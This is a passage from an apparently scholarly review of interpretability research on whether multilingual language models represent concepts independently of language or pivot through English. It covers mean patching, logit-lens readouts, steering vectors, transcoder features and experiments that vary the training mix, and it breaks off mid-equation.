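Dumas and colleagues set out two hypotheses. On the independence hypothesis, the model identifies the same concept whatever language the input word is in, and the last layers turn that concept into a word of the output language. On the entanglement hypothesis, every concept is tied to a language. To translate from French to Chinese, the model would have to convert the French version of LEMON into the Chinese version by a procedure specific to that pair of languages.

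The hypotheses differ in how much a model has to learn. With $n$ languages, independence takes one procedure for each output language, and entanglement takes one for each ordered pair:

$$n \quad \text{against} \quad n(n-1)$$

For ten languages, a model would need 10 procedures if it stored concepts apart from language, but 90 if it needed a separate one for each translation direction. Llama 2's training data contained little French and Chinese together, so the model probably had few chances to learn a French-to-Chinese procedure. This makes entanglement the less likely hypothesis before any experiment, though the model might still have learned separate procedures for some pairs.

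The next experiment produced the missing combination, the source prompt's concept in the receiving prompt's language. The experimenters patched the last token of "citron", the word to be translated, instead of the final quotation mark. Because the final position seems to collect the concept over several layers, they replaced the state at that token after a chosen layer and after every later one. The rest of the receiving prompt still called for Chinese. When the replacement began anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15, the model answered 书 ("book") with very high probability. When it began later, the model answered 柠檬 ("lemon"), because the final position had already collected that concept.

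Llama 2 7B can therefore take BOOK from a German-to-Italian prompt and express it in Chinese. This is consistent with both hypotheses, because a model with entangled concepts could apply a German-to-Chinese procedure to the German version of BOOK.

Mean patching should separate them. If concept and language parts simply add up, averaging over several languages keeps the concept at full strength and weakens the language parts. If these have the same length $r$ and are at right angles to each other, the length of their average is

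$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i} \right\rVert = \frac{r}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With five languages, this is about 45% of the original length, so the concept should stand out more clearly than in any single state. On the entanglement hypothesis there is no common part to preserve. The average is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C,\ell_i}$$

where $z_{C,\ell_i}$ is the version of the concept that belongs to language $\ell_i$. Each version enters at a fifth of its strength, and the model has no procedure for translating the mixture. The probability of the right Chinese word should fall.

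The experimenters averaged donor states from five prompts for the same concept. The prompts' input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and their output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The experimenters then put the average in place of the French word in the receiving prompt. The probability of the donor's concept in Chinese was higher than with a single donor.

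To test whether averaging alone caused the rise, for example by smoothing out the effects of particular example words, the experimenters averaged five German-to-Italian prompts that differed only in their solved examples. The probability did not rise, so the gain comes from using different languages. Dumas and colleagues compare averaging across languages to a majority vote, since the model may misread a word in one language but is unlikely to misread its translations in the same way.

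The result is strong evidence against fully entangled concepts but weaker evidence against partial entanglement. Suppose the versions of BOOK in different languages are distinct but similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 between any two. The average of five such vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with each of them. A procedure made for the German version might well work on a vector that close to it. Dumas and colleagues also leave open the possibility that concepts and languages are entangled in subtler ways.

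A smaller weakness is that Chinese was both the answer language and one of the five input languages, so one donor prompt contained the Chinese word the model was supposed to produce. This cannot explain why a single German-to-Italian donor also worked, but it might explain part of the gain from averaging.

### From single words to definitions

Producing the right word shows that the model can name the concept. Dumas and colleagues also had the model write definitions to test whether an averaged state contains enough information to describe the concept.

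The receiving prompt lists words with their definitions, all in one language, and ends with a new word to define. The experimenters replace the states at the last token of that word, at all layers, with states averaged over donor prompts for a different concept. The donor prompts are either translation prompts or definition prompts in other languages. If the word to define is "lemon" and the donor concept is BOOK, the model should define a book.

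A separate network converts each definition into a vector. The score is the similarity between this vector and the average vector of the BabelNet definitions of the concept. Dumas and colleagues compared the patched definitions with four others:

- a genuine BabelNet definition, left out of the average;
- the definition that the model writes when the prompt contains the right word and nobody intervenes;
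- the definition that it writes when the prompt contains a foreign word for the concept;
- the word itself, repeated in place of a definition.

They also measured the similarity to definitions of other concepts, to show what a score for an unrelated text looks like.

In English, Chinese and French, the patched definitions scored about as well as definitions from ordinary prompts, or better. Averaging over several languages gave slightly better results, as it had for translation. States from translation prompts worked about as well as states from definition prompts, so the model seems to form a similar concept for both tasks. Aya 23 8B and a Gemma model showed the same trends, and the Gemma model also showed them with definitions in Estonian.

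This makes it less likely that mean patching works only because the answers are single words. None of the donor prompts for the English definitions contained any English, yet the model could write an English description from the average of their activations.

The score is a rough measure, though, because the network that computes it is multilingual and gives similar vectors to translations of the same sentence. A definition of a book in English would score nearly as well as one in Chinese, even if the prompt called for Chinese. The scores therefore show that the model picked up the right concept, but are weak evidence that it used the right language.

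### Repeating the test with more words and languages

The gain from averaging also appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. These models differ in size, architecture and training data.

*Decomposing the activations of Large Language Models* (Sándor, 2025), a student project at Eötvös Loránd University, reproduced the three ranges of layers in Llama 3.1 8B with Russian in place of Chinese. Sándor then tested more directly whether the model's state is a sum of a language part and a concept part. He computed a vector for each language and each concept by averaging, subtracted one from the state at the final position, and added another. This changed the output language or the concept, and he could change both in the same run. But he found no clear sign that the language vectors and the concept vectors lie in separate, well-defined subspaces, although his sample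 of 123 concepts and 13 languages was small for testing this. The strict independence that Dumas and colleagues describe, with the two parts at right angles, would require such subspaces.

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that mainly uses EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for European languages, in 26 versions that its developers saved during training. English made up half of the data for the first 90% of training and about a third after that. The concepts come from a word list that human translators put into 13 languages. The experimenters made 256 pairs from 398 nouns, including rare and abstract ones such as "afterworld".

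The design avoids some weaknesses of the original. Körner and colleagues excluded English and both languages of the receiving prompt from the donor prompts, which still left 42 language pairs to average for a French-to-English prompt. They also checked the whole word instead of its first token, because "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token but mean different things.

For comparison, they had the model translate the donor's concept between the receiving prompt's languages without a patch. For most language pairs, patching in the averaged state gave similar or better accuracy throughout training. The model could use concepts from a mixture of other languages from early in training, and there was no sign of a long first phase in which each language had its own concepts.

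Native speakers examined the answers and found that some of the gain came from resolving ambiguous words and no longer copying French words, rather than from better translation. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Translating normally, the model might answer "avocado", but with the averaged state patched in, it answered "attorney", the meaning in the word list. The words for "lawyer" in other languages don't also mean "avocado", so the average retains only the shared meaning. The model also copied French "tour" into English when translating normally, but gave "tower" with the patch.

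These cases show that averaging can raise the score by removing a second meaning that only one language's word has, or by stopping the model from copying. This may explain part of the rise that Dumas and colleagues found. It doesn't undermine the case for shared concepts, because the model still needs a common meaning to fall back on, but the size of the gain doesn't measure how independent of language the concepts are.

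The results also depended on the word and the output language. For the rarest words, patching gave more wrong answers than normal translation from French or Spanish into English. Körner and colleagues suggest that the model's representations of rare concepts are poorly aligned across languages. The gains from patching were largest for output in English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data. So even if concepts are shared across languages, the model accesses them better in some languages than in others.

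### Averaging would also preserve an English form

This evidence counts against a model that stores the concept BOOK separately for each language, but it does not rule out one that first turns every word into English.

Suppose the middle layers convert "Buch", "libro" and "книга" into the English form of BOOK, written $e_{\text{BOOK}}$, and keep some trace of the original language. The average of $k$ such states is

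$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(e_{\text{BOOK}} + z_{\ell_i}\big) = e_{\text{BOOK}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

This equation is the same as the one for the independence hypothesis, except that $e_{\text{BOOK}}$ replaces the language-free concept. Averaging removes only what differs between the donors, and on the pivot view they share the English form, so it remains. The last layers would then convert the English form into Chinese, and the model would answer 书.

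The pivot view predicts the rise in probability just as well. If the model sometimes converts a German or Russian word into the wrong English one, averaging over five languages will favor the right one. The control with a single language pair would show no gain, because all five of its prompts contain the same German word and would tend to produce the same mistake.

A model that pivots through English needs one procedure into English for each input language and one out of English for each output language, rather than one for every pair of languages. That is nearly as few as it would need if its concepts were independent of language. The two hypotheses of Dumas and colleagues do not include this case. Their test checks whether the donors share something the model can use, and that could be an English form.

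The patching experiment doesn't show that the states in the first 15 layers are language-free. A replacement that begins at layer 0 also covers all later layers, and one that begins at layer 15 works about as well, so the information that matters must reach the final position after layer 15. The model could therefore use the earlier layers to convert "Buch" into English and still produce the same result.

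The donor and receiving prompts in the translation test contain no English words or labels, but this doesn't answer the objection either, because the model would produce the English form internally.

Wendler and colleagues had already argued from the geometry of Llama 2's hidden states that the model works with concepts rather than English words. The patching results added causal evidence. Changing the form that the model shares across languages changes its answer, which confirms that the model uses that form. But whether the shared form is English still depends on the geometric evidence, which was less conclusive.

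### What the plots show for English words

The plots in the workshop paper include a curve for English, which shows the combined probability that the model answers with an English word for either concept, such as "book" or "lemon". Dumas and colleagues do not discuss this curve in the text.

The plot of output probabilities cannot show whether the model passes through English, because it tracks the model's final answer. In the mean-patching test, the Chinese word for the donor's concept had a very high probability when the replacement began at layers 0 to 15. Probabilities add up to one, so little was left for English. A model that passes through English and then fully converts its answer to Chinese would produce the same plot as a model that never uses English.

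A low English curve would still rule out a simpler account, in which the average is just an English word that the model copies out whenever the languages become confused. If that were so, English answers should have replaced the Chinese ones, but they did not.

The patchscope plot is more relevant because it shows what can be read from the donor's state at each layer, with separate curves for Italian and English. If English could be read before Italian, that would repeat the logit-lens pattern with a better instrument, since the patchscope uses the model's own later layers to interpret the state. Dumas and colleagues comment only on the Italian curve. But an English peak would be hard to interpret, because the repetition prompt contains English words ("king", "hello"), which may themselves encourage an English answer.

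### A donor that contains only English

A control in *When Meanings Meet* comes closest to answering this. Besides the mixed donors without English, Körner and colleagues used a donor prompt in which the model only copies English words, such as "curtain" to "curtain". They expected this prompt to be a strong competitor because English dominates the training data.

If mixed donors work because each contains an English form, then an English word should supply that form most cleanly and work at least as well as a mixture of Finnish, Polish, Spanish and other languages.

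When the output language was English, the English donor did best early in training, though the mixed donors did nearly as well. When the output language was Chinese or Russian, the English donor was consistently equal to or worse than the mixed donors. Körner and colleagues found this surprising because the model translates well from English into both languages. No patch did better in either language than normal translation from English.

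This is evidence against a simple pivot, but the comparison favors the mixed donors. They are averages over dozens of language pairs, which removes second meanings and occasional mistakes, while the English donor is a single prompt. A single donor in the receiving prompt's own languages did no better than normal translation, and it did worse for languages with little training data. The English donor came close to the mixed donors without averaging, which could even suggest that English states are unusually good.

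The copying task is also a problem because a model can copy "curtain" without working out what it means, so the resulting state may contain less of the concept than the state from a translation prompt. It would be fairer to compare copying in English with copying in one other language at a time.

The course of training provides some further evidence against the pivot view. If EuroLLM first learned concepts in English and later attached other languages to them, the English donor should have become effective before the mixed ones. With Chinese and Russian output, they became effective together. But the earliest saved version had already seen about 48 billion tokens, so an English phase before that would not show up in the results.

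Körner and colleagues also tested OLMo-2 7B, a model trained on an English corpus that probably contained other languages only by accident. In this model, the English donor generally did better than the mixed donors, especially early in training. This fits the idea that reliance on English depends on the training mix. However, all the OLMo-2 tests used English as the output language, and with English output the English donor had an advantage in EuroLLM too. The tests therefore don't show whether OLMo-2 also needs English to translate from French to Chinese.

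### Two readings of the same sharing

Other researchers describe the same evidence of shared representations in opposite terms. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) assumes that the English region of a model's hidden states is effectively the region all languages share, and uses English to represent that region throughout. Dumas and colleagues call the shared representation language-free. The mean-patching results are compatible with both descriptions.

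In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut and colleagues reject the language-free reading because English steering vectors worked better than those for other languages. They suggest two ways to reconcile their results with those of Dumas and colleagues, one of which is that a model may encode a concept in a form it does not use when generating text. This could apply to the logit-lens results of Wendler and colleagues, but it fits the patching results badly, because a state the model did not use could not have changed its answer.

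They also suggest that the tasks differ. A translation prompt has one right answer, and the model only has to express a concept it already has. An open prompt about a visit to the zoo requires it to choose what to write about. A model might translate "citron" through a language-free concept but choose what to write about in a form closer to English. This remains possible because neither side has run its intervention on the other's task.

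*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) suggests why the two readings are hard to separate. It describes patching averaged activity in individual attention heads between prompts with different output languages. In Aya Expanse and Llama, patching did not produce the usual pattern of changes when English was one of the two languages. The paper's tentative explanation is that English represents meaning "in a more neutral way", which would make it harder to steer a state toward or away from English.

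In terms of the sum, the English form of a concept is

$$e_C = z_C + z_{\text{English}}$$

If the English part is large and later layers depend on it, the model has an English pivot. If it is close to zero, the English form and the language-free concept are almost the same vector, and it matters little which name we use. Mean patching cannot measure the English part, because if every donor contains it, the average does too.

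### Nouns that every language has

The concepts in these experiments are unusually easy to separate from language. Dumas and colleagues took theirs from a list of 200 things one can draw, such as books and lemons. Körner and colleagues added abstract and rare words, but used only nouns. A noun for a common object means much the same in German and Chinese, whereas prepositions, verb endings and word order differ greatly.

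*Translation Heads* (2026) extends patching to sentences, a harder test, using prompts that contain several translated sentences followed by a new one. It compares each intact prompt with two corrupted versions, one for the output language and one for the translation itself, to find the attention heads responsible for each. This can show whether a model handles language and meaning separately in whole sentences. But all 20 directions tested in Gemma 3 12B, and those reported for the other models, are to or from English. Because English is already in the prompt or required in the answer, the experiment cannot show whether a model would use it as a step between two other languages.

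Grammar may be harder to separate from language than meaning is, at least in some models. *Separating Syntax from Language* finds that language and sentence structure are more closely tied in Aya Expanse than in mGPT or Llama 3. A model could therefore represent nouns independently of language and still process sentence structure in a way that depends on the language.

Dumas and colleagues also did not test concepts peculiar to one language. Their example is German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature that someone has when alone in the woods. Mean patching is poorly suited to such concepts because it needs donors in several languages that all have a word for the concept. Nearly all concepts that meet this requirement also have a common English word. "Waldeinsamkeit" does not, so a model that had to put everything into English would probably lose part of its meaning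 when translating it into Chinese.

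## The view that a shared space leans towards the dominant training language

On the shared-space view, the disagreement between the pivot view and the language-free view is a matter of degree. All languages share one region of hidden states, but the main training language has an advantage there, as Wendler and colleagues suggested for Llama 2.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, turned the idea into two inequalities. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience, in which a central hub in the brain connects what we know from sight, sound and language. Let $x$ be a Chinese text, $x'$ its English translation and $y'$ an unrelated English text. If the model has a shared space, then in the middle layers

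$$\cos\big(h(x), h(x')\big) > \cos\big(h(x), h(y')\big)$$

If the space also leans towards English, the state for a Chinese text should lie closer to the English word for what comes next than to the Chinese one. After 这篇论文太难 ("this paper is so hard to"), "write" should score higher than 写:

$$u_{\text{English word}}^\top h(x) > u_{\text{Chinese word}}^\top h(x)$$

A model could satisfy the sharing condition without leaning towards any one language. The view therefore predicts that in a model with no main training language, translations should still lie close together, but no language should have an advantage. On the pivot view, such a model would have no obvious language to work through.

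### Translations that lie close together

To test for sharing, Wu and colleagues compared the last-token hidden states of 5,260 professionally translated English-Chinese sentence pairs, layer by layer. They put each sentence in a template that continued with "This represents", because the models tended to switch to English after a complete sentence. That switch would have made the Chinese states look more English than they were.

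A model's states for any two texts may point in roughly the same direction, so the experimenters subtracted the average similarity of sentence pairs that were not translations of each other. The states for translations were more similar than this baseline in Llama 2, Llama 3, the mainly Chinese Baichuan 2 and the multilingual BLOOM, most clearly in the middle layers.

To test for the lean towards English, they ran Llama 3 on 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia and used the logit lens to measure the probability of the next word and its English translation at each layer. Neither was readable in the early layers. From layer 17 until layer 31, the English word was more probable than the Chinese word that came next. So the pattern Wendler and colleagues found with word lists also appears with ordinary Chinese prose.

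### Changing Chinese, arithmetic and images with English words

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this space, beginning with the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text. They subtracted the state for "Bad" from the state for "Good" at layer 17, multiplied the difference by 5 and added it near the start of the text, in either direction. They compared this English vector with vectors from "Bueno" and "Malo", or their Chinese equivalents. Each test used 1,000 text openings and ten random seeds, and separate models scored the continuations for sentiment, fluency and relevance.

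The English words generally worked about as well as words in the language of the text, and sometimes better. When Llama 2 continued Spanish text, its average sentiment score was 0.144 without steering. The negative Spanish vector left it at 0.143, but the English one lowered it to 0.097, a drop about twice as large as the variation between seeds. Relevance barely changed (0.850 without steering, 0.847 with either vector). In one Chinese condition, the Chinese vector raised Llama 2's average perplexity, a measure of disfluency, from 15 to 546. A few collapsed runs probably account for this, because the variation between seeds was very large. The English vector caused no such collapse.

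These results resemble the advantage of English steering vectors in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, and in both cases the explanation may just be that the English vector is more accurate, especially when each vector comes from a single pair of words.

The other interventions used inputs that are not in a human language at all:

| Input | Model | Change, made with English words | What counted as success | Best result |
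|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums such as "4=1+3" | Llama 2, Llama 3 | the next number becomes one smaller | "2+1" in place of "3" | over 90% of 846 sums |
| Python calls such as "range(end)" | Llama 2 | "end" becomes "start" | "range(0, end)" | 67% of 159 calls |
| Images of two colors | Chameleon | one color becomes a third | the model names the new color and the unaltered one | over 80% of 48 cases |
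| Animal sounds | SALMONN | one animal becomes another | the answer to "Is this animal a mammal?" shifts | larger shift with a stronger vector |

The image and sound experiments control for the possibility that inserting a word simply makes the model more likely to write it. In the image experiment, inserting "green" would then make the model misname both colors, so Wu and colleagues altered only one half of the image and required a correct answer for the other. In the sound experiment, the inserted word names an animal but the answer is "yes" or "no", so the model can't answer correctly by repeating the word.

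The arithmetic result is weaker evidence than its success rate suggests. Wu and colleagues argue that the extra "+1" shows the vector affected the model's reasoning, because the model had to correct the sum. But once the model has written "4=1+2", that text is part of its input, and "+1" is the correct continuation whatever caused the 2. The extra term does show that the model could still add despite the vector. The intervention also came late, at layer 25 in Llama 3 and layer 30 in Llama 2, whose 7B version has only 32 layers. At that depth, it may affect the choice of the next token more than the calculation.

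All four experiments in the table used English words only. They show that later layers respond meaningfully to English-derived directions even when the input contains no English, which is good causal evidence for a shared space. Showing that this space leans towards English would also require finding that the same changes work less well with Spanish or Chinese words, a comparison that only the sentiment experiment made.

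### Three swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small".

Lindsey and colleagues mainly used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the output of a model's MLPs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's internal state, a transcoder replaces part of the computation, so researchers can trace which features activate which others. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Because the transcoder only approximates the model, they treated its results as hypotheses and tested them by changing features in the model itself.

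In all three languages, features for smallness and for antonyms together activated features for largeness. Separate features recognized the language of the prompt, partly from the opening quotation mark, and selected the word for "large" in that language. The experimenters swapped each part on its own:

- **The operation.** At the final token, in the middle layers, they suppressed the antonym features and inserted synonym features from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
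- **The operand.** At the token for "small", "petit" or 小, they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model answered with an antonym of "hot" in the right language.
- **The language.** At the final token, in the first few layers, they replaced the features that recognize one language with those for another. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

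Lindsey and colleagues show examples in which these swaps worked but give no success rates. They present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as an estimate of how common they are. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

In the operation swap, the experimenters had to insert the synonym features at an unnatural strength, six times their normal activation. The answer began to change at about four times normal activation, and this threshold was similar in English, French and Chinese. If the synonym features belonged to English, we would expect the French and Chinese prompts to need a higher activation.

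The features themselves are harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues call them language-independent because they activate on text in many languages and 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups were active for all three prompts. As with mean patching, a shared English form would give the same result. Only 10 of the 27 had enough influence to remain in the simplified diagrams for every prompt, so the languages overlap more in which features are active than in which are influential.

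Lindsey and colleagues nevertheless call English "mechanistically privileged", for two reasons. First, the shared features for largeness act more strongly and directly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on additional features for saying "large" in French or Chinese. Second, the English quotation mark promotes the English word mainly by suppressing a group of features that would hold back "large" in English and promote it in other languages, making English the default.

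Wendler and colleagues attributed English's advantage to the concept itself. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the evidence for an advantage comes from the step between the concept and the word, so the concept could be equally close to all three languages.

A broader test compared the features that were active on whole paragraphs and on their translations. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active in two texts, the overlap is

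$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Compared with unrelated paragraphs, translations shared many features in the middle layers and few at either end of the model. Translations shared more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two languages written in the Latin alphabet.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later noticed that the overlap also grows with the length of the text. Longer texts might contain more accidental matches, so they measured the overlap between English and French paragraphs separately for the first and last sentences. In matching paragraphs, the last sentences shared more features than the first, while in unrelated paragraphs they shared fewer. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that tests with single-word prompts may underestimate how much two languages share, because the model builds up its representation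 of the meaning as it processes more text.

### Grammatical features in twenty-three languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied grammatical categories such as number, gender and tense rather than word meanings. They used 23 languages and two models: Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya 23 8B, which was designed for those languages.

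1. For each category in each language, they trained a simple classifier to detect the category from the hidden states at layer 16, halfway through the model.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's decision.
3. They kept the 32 most influential features for each language and category, and measured how many of them different languages had in common.
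4. They ablated features and measured how often the classifiers were still right.

The overlap between languages reached 50% for some categories. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Ablating all features that mattered in at least two languages reduced the average accuracy in Llama 3 to 61%, which the paper describes as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%. These classifiers therefore rely mostly on a small set of features that many languages share.

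There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of this effect. First, the autoencoders learned their features mostly from English text. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoders could also reconstruct states from other languages, but a feature that appears only in Hindi or Turkish was unlikely to get its own direction, which would make the languages look more alike. Second, the ablation measures the accuracy of classifiers that the model itself never uses.

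Brinkmann and colleagues addressed the problem with the classifiers by changing features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Setting a single shared feature to an artificial value often turned a singular into a plural or a present tense into a past one, usually without disturbing the other categories. For some categories, one feature was not enough. They had to tune the strength of the change for each language and category, and some outputs became nonsense. Features with a large effect on a classifier did not always have a similar effect on what the model wrote.

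These results are consistent with earlier work on Aya Expanse, which found that language and sentence structure were closely tied. A model can use one feature for "plural" in French and Turkish and still need separate mechanisms for their word order and endings.

The overlap was about the same in Llama 3 as in Aya 23, so balanced training is evidently not necessary for shared grammar, at least at this scale. Brinkmann and colleagues still think it reasonable to assume that the shared concepts are biased towards the way they work in English, but their experiments did not measure this. A direct check could test whether Llama 3 represents a category that English lacks, such as grammatical gender on nouns, less well than number or tense.

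### Models with another main language

If the lean comes from the training data, it should change when the data changes. Several groups have applied the logit lens to models with other training mixes:

| Model | Training text | Language that leads in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 90% English | English |
| Baichuan 2 | mainly Chinese | Chinese, even when the text is English |
| BLOOM | no dominant language | none |
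| Swallow | Llama 2, then more text that was 90% Japanese | English, with a clear share of Japanese |
| LLM-jp | half English, half Japanese | depends on the output language |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | Llama 2, then more Chinese text | Chinese |
| Aya 23 8B | 23 languages | English, with several others |

The clearest reversal is in Baichuan 2. Wu and colleagues found that when the model processes English text, its middle layers are closer to Chinese and only its final layers are closer to English. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that English itself is especially suited to be a common language for models.

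BLOOM would be the best test of whether languages can share a space that doesn't lean towards one of them, because its translations lie close together and no language dominates. But earlier work found that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for BLOOM, and Wu and colleagues found mostly meaningless symbols when they inspected the decoded tokens. BLOOM's states may therefore lean towards one language without the lens detecting it.

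*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared the 13B versions of Llama 2, Swallow and LLM-jp on translation, repetition and cloze tasks using 166 words. Swallow started from the weights of Llama 2 and trained on a further 100 billion tokens, so it differs from Llama 2 mainly in this extra training. When the output was Japanese, Llama 2's middle layers showed English, while Swallow's showed both English and Japanese. LLM-jp showed almost no English on the Japanese repetition and cloze tasks.

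The results for French and Chinese, which are not main training languages for any of the three models, were more surprising. In LLM-jp, English was more probable than Japanese when the output was French, but Japanese was more probable than English when the output was Chinese. If the model used a single pivot language, that language would be the same for both outputs. A shared space with two well-trained languages could produce this pattern if French concepts or words are closer to English ones and Chinese concepts or words are closer to Japanese ones.

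But shared spelling may explain part of it. Zhong and colleagues calculated the probability of a word by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They chose Chinese and Japanese words that are written differently, but their example, "principle", is 原则 in Chinese and 原則 in Japanese, which share the first character. A state that makes the Chinese word more probable would then make the Japanese one more probable too. French "principe" and English "principle" have the same problem. Swallow also did not follow the pattern when translating between French and Chinese, because Japanese was more probable with French output than with Chinese.

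Zhong and colleagues also looked at questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which month the school year starts in Japan. The middle layers decoded to answers typical of the dominant language's culture, and later layers moved to the correct ones. If this holds up, the lean could affect facts as well as words, though a readout is not enough to tell whether the early answer influenced the final one.

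*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* compared Aya 23 8B with Llama 3.1 8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B on 54 translation tasks. When translating from English to Chinese, Aya 23 showed some Japanese in layers 20 to 27, although the prompt contained none, while Llama 3.1 showed little besides English until the end. But English was still the strongest language in Aya 23. The lean towards English may survive balanced training, or the training may have been less balanced than it seems; the developers have not published the data. In all three models, the output language affected the readout more than the input language did. The output language changed the activation of 12 of the 13 languages tested, while the input language changed 7.

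These comparisons are consistent with a lean that follows the training data, but the models also differ in developer, size and architecture. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) found that such layer-by-layer readouts vary little with the subject of the text but can differ substantially between models. Even models that started from the same weights can have different vocabularies. Swallow has 43,176 tokens, compared with Llama 2's 32,000, and Chinese-LLaMA-2 added about 20,000. These additions give more Japanese or Chinese words their own tokens, which makes those languages easier to read with the logit lens even if the model represents concepts in the same way.

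### Retraining a model on different language mixes

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, avoided most of these problems by changing the training mix. They trained four versions of a small GPT-2-style model, with 12 layers and 178 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. They trained a fifth version without English. All five used the same tokenizer, trained on equal amounts of the five languages.

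They then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model and measured how evenly its features responded to the languages. If $p_l$ is the share of a feature's active sequences that are in language $l$, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l$$

A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. In every mix, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model without English showed the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6.

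English is therefore not necessary for a shared space. This result is stronger than the BLOOM readout because it comes from a controlled comparison and doesn't rely on the logit lens. It doesn't rule out a pivot through another language, such as French, but the training data contained equal amounts of each language, so there is no obvious reason to expect a pivot through one of them.

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is a property of the architecture. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because the pattern did not appear in their 4-layer models and all the models they trained were far smaller than the ones people use. They did find a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 1B.

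To measure the lean, they compared the features specific to each language. The overlap between the other languages' features and the English ones rose from about 77% in the 20% mix to 84% in the 90% mix. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. Each sequence has only one language, so a feature could be specific to two languages only if exactly half of its sequences came from each, and the overlap should be close to zero. The experimenters may have calculated something else, such as how often a feature is active within each language. Until that is clear, the rise is weak evidence that more English in training pulls the other languages towards English.

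Harrasse and colleagues varied only the share of English, so none of their models had a different main language. The most direct test would be to train a copy on 90% Chinese with the same tokenizer and see whether the advantage moves to Chinese, as the readout from Baichuan 2 suggests.

Their interventions give better evidence of the effect of an unbalanced mix. In one prompt, the model has to name the opposite of "men". In the models trained on 90% and 70% English, the graphs for the languages that failed lacked a group of features for men and women that the English graph had. For Arabic, the group appeared only when English fell to 50%. The model gave the correct Arabic answer when the experimenters added the missing features and weakened others that led it to repeat "men". This shows that the later layers can use the features in Arabic. But the experimenters searched over a wide range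 of strengths until the intervention worked, so it does not show that the missing features were the only cause of the failure.

On this account, a large share of English in the training data leaves the shared features in place but makes them harder to reach from other languages. English also has an advantage in output. Harrasse and colleagues removed the late-layer features of one language and added those of another. This made the word in the new language much more likely, but making it the model's top prediction usually took further changes. Dominant languages had fewer of these late-layer features than other languages did. Harrasse and colleagues take this to mean that English needs less signal because it is the default, as Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

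The benefit of a large main language may not depend on how closely other languages are related to it. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages. Using English as the main language improved results across language families, and choosing a main language from within a family did not consistently help that family more. We would expect this if models store what they learn from English in a space that all languages can use. But the study measured only performance, and a model that translated everything into English could benefit in the same way.

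The amount of training text cannot explain all of English's advantage, because English still activated the relevant features most strongly in the training mix where all five languages had equal shares. Harrasse and colleagues attribute part of this to tokenization. Their tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of each language, but it split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average and English words into 1.53. Of the Arabic fragments, 89% carried no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English ones. The layers up to layer 3 have to reassemble the Arabic words before the model can connect them to a concept, and a weaker signal reaches the shared features.

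## Whether a state that reads as English is doing its work in English

Applying Llama 2's output matrix to its middle-layer states yields English words. Researchers disagree about whether later layers use those states as English, as the pivot view holds, or whether the English words are a by-product of decoding the states with that matrix.

Training fits that matrix to the states of the last layer, and nothing requires a middle layer to produce states that the matrix can read. The readout also exaggerates small differences. For two words in the same state $h$, the ratio of probabilities is

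$$\frac{P_l(\text{flower})}{P_l(\text{花})} = e^{(u_{\text{flower}} - u_{\text{花}})^\top h}$$

If "flower" scores 20 and 花 scores 17, "flower" is about 20 times as probable. So English can have nearly all the probability in a plot even when the state is only a little closer to the English word.

English words may even lead for a reason unrelated to the text. Let $c$ be the average hidden state at a layer and $h'$ the part peculiar to one prompt. Leaving out the rescaling step again, the scores are

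$$Uh = Uc + Uh'$$

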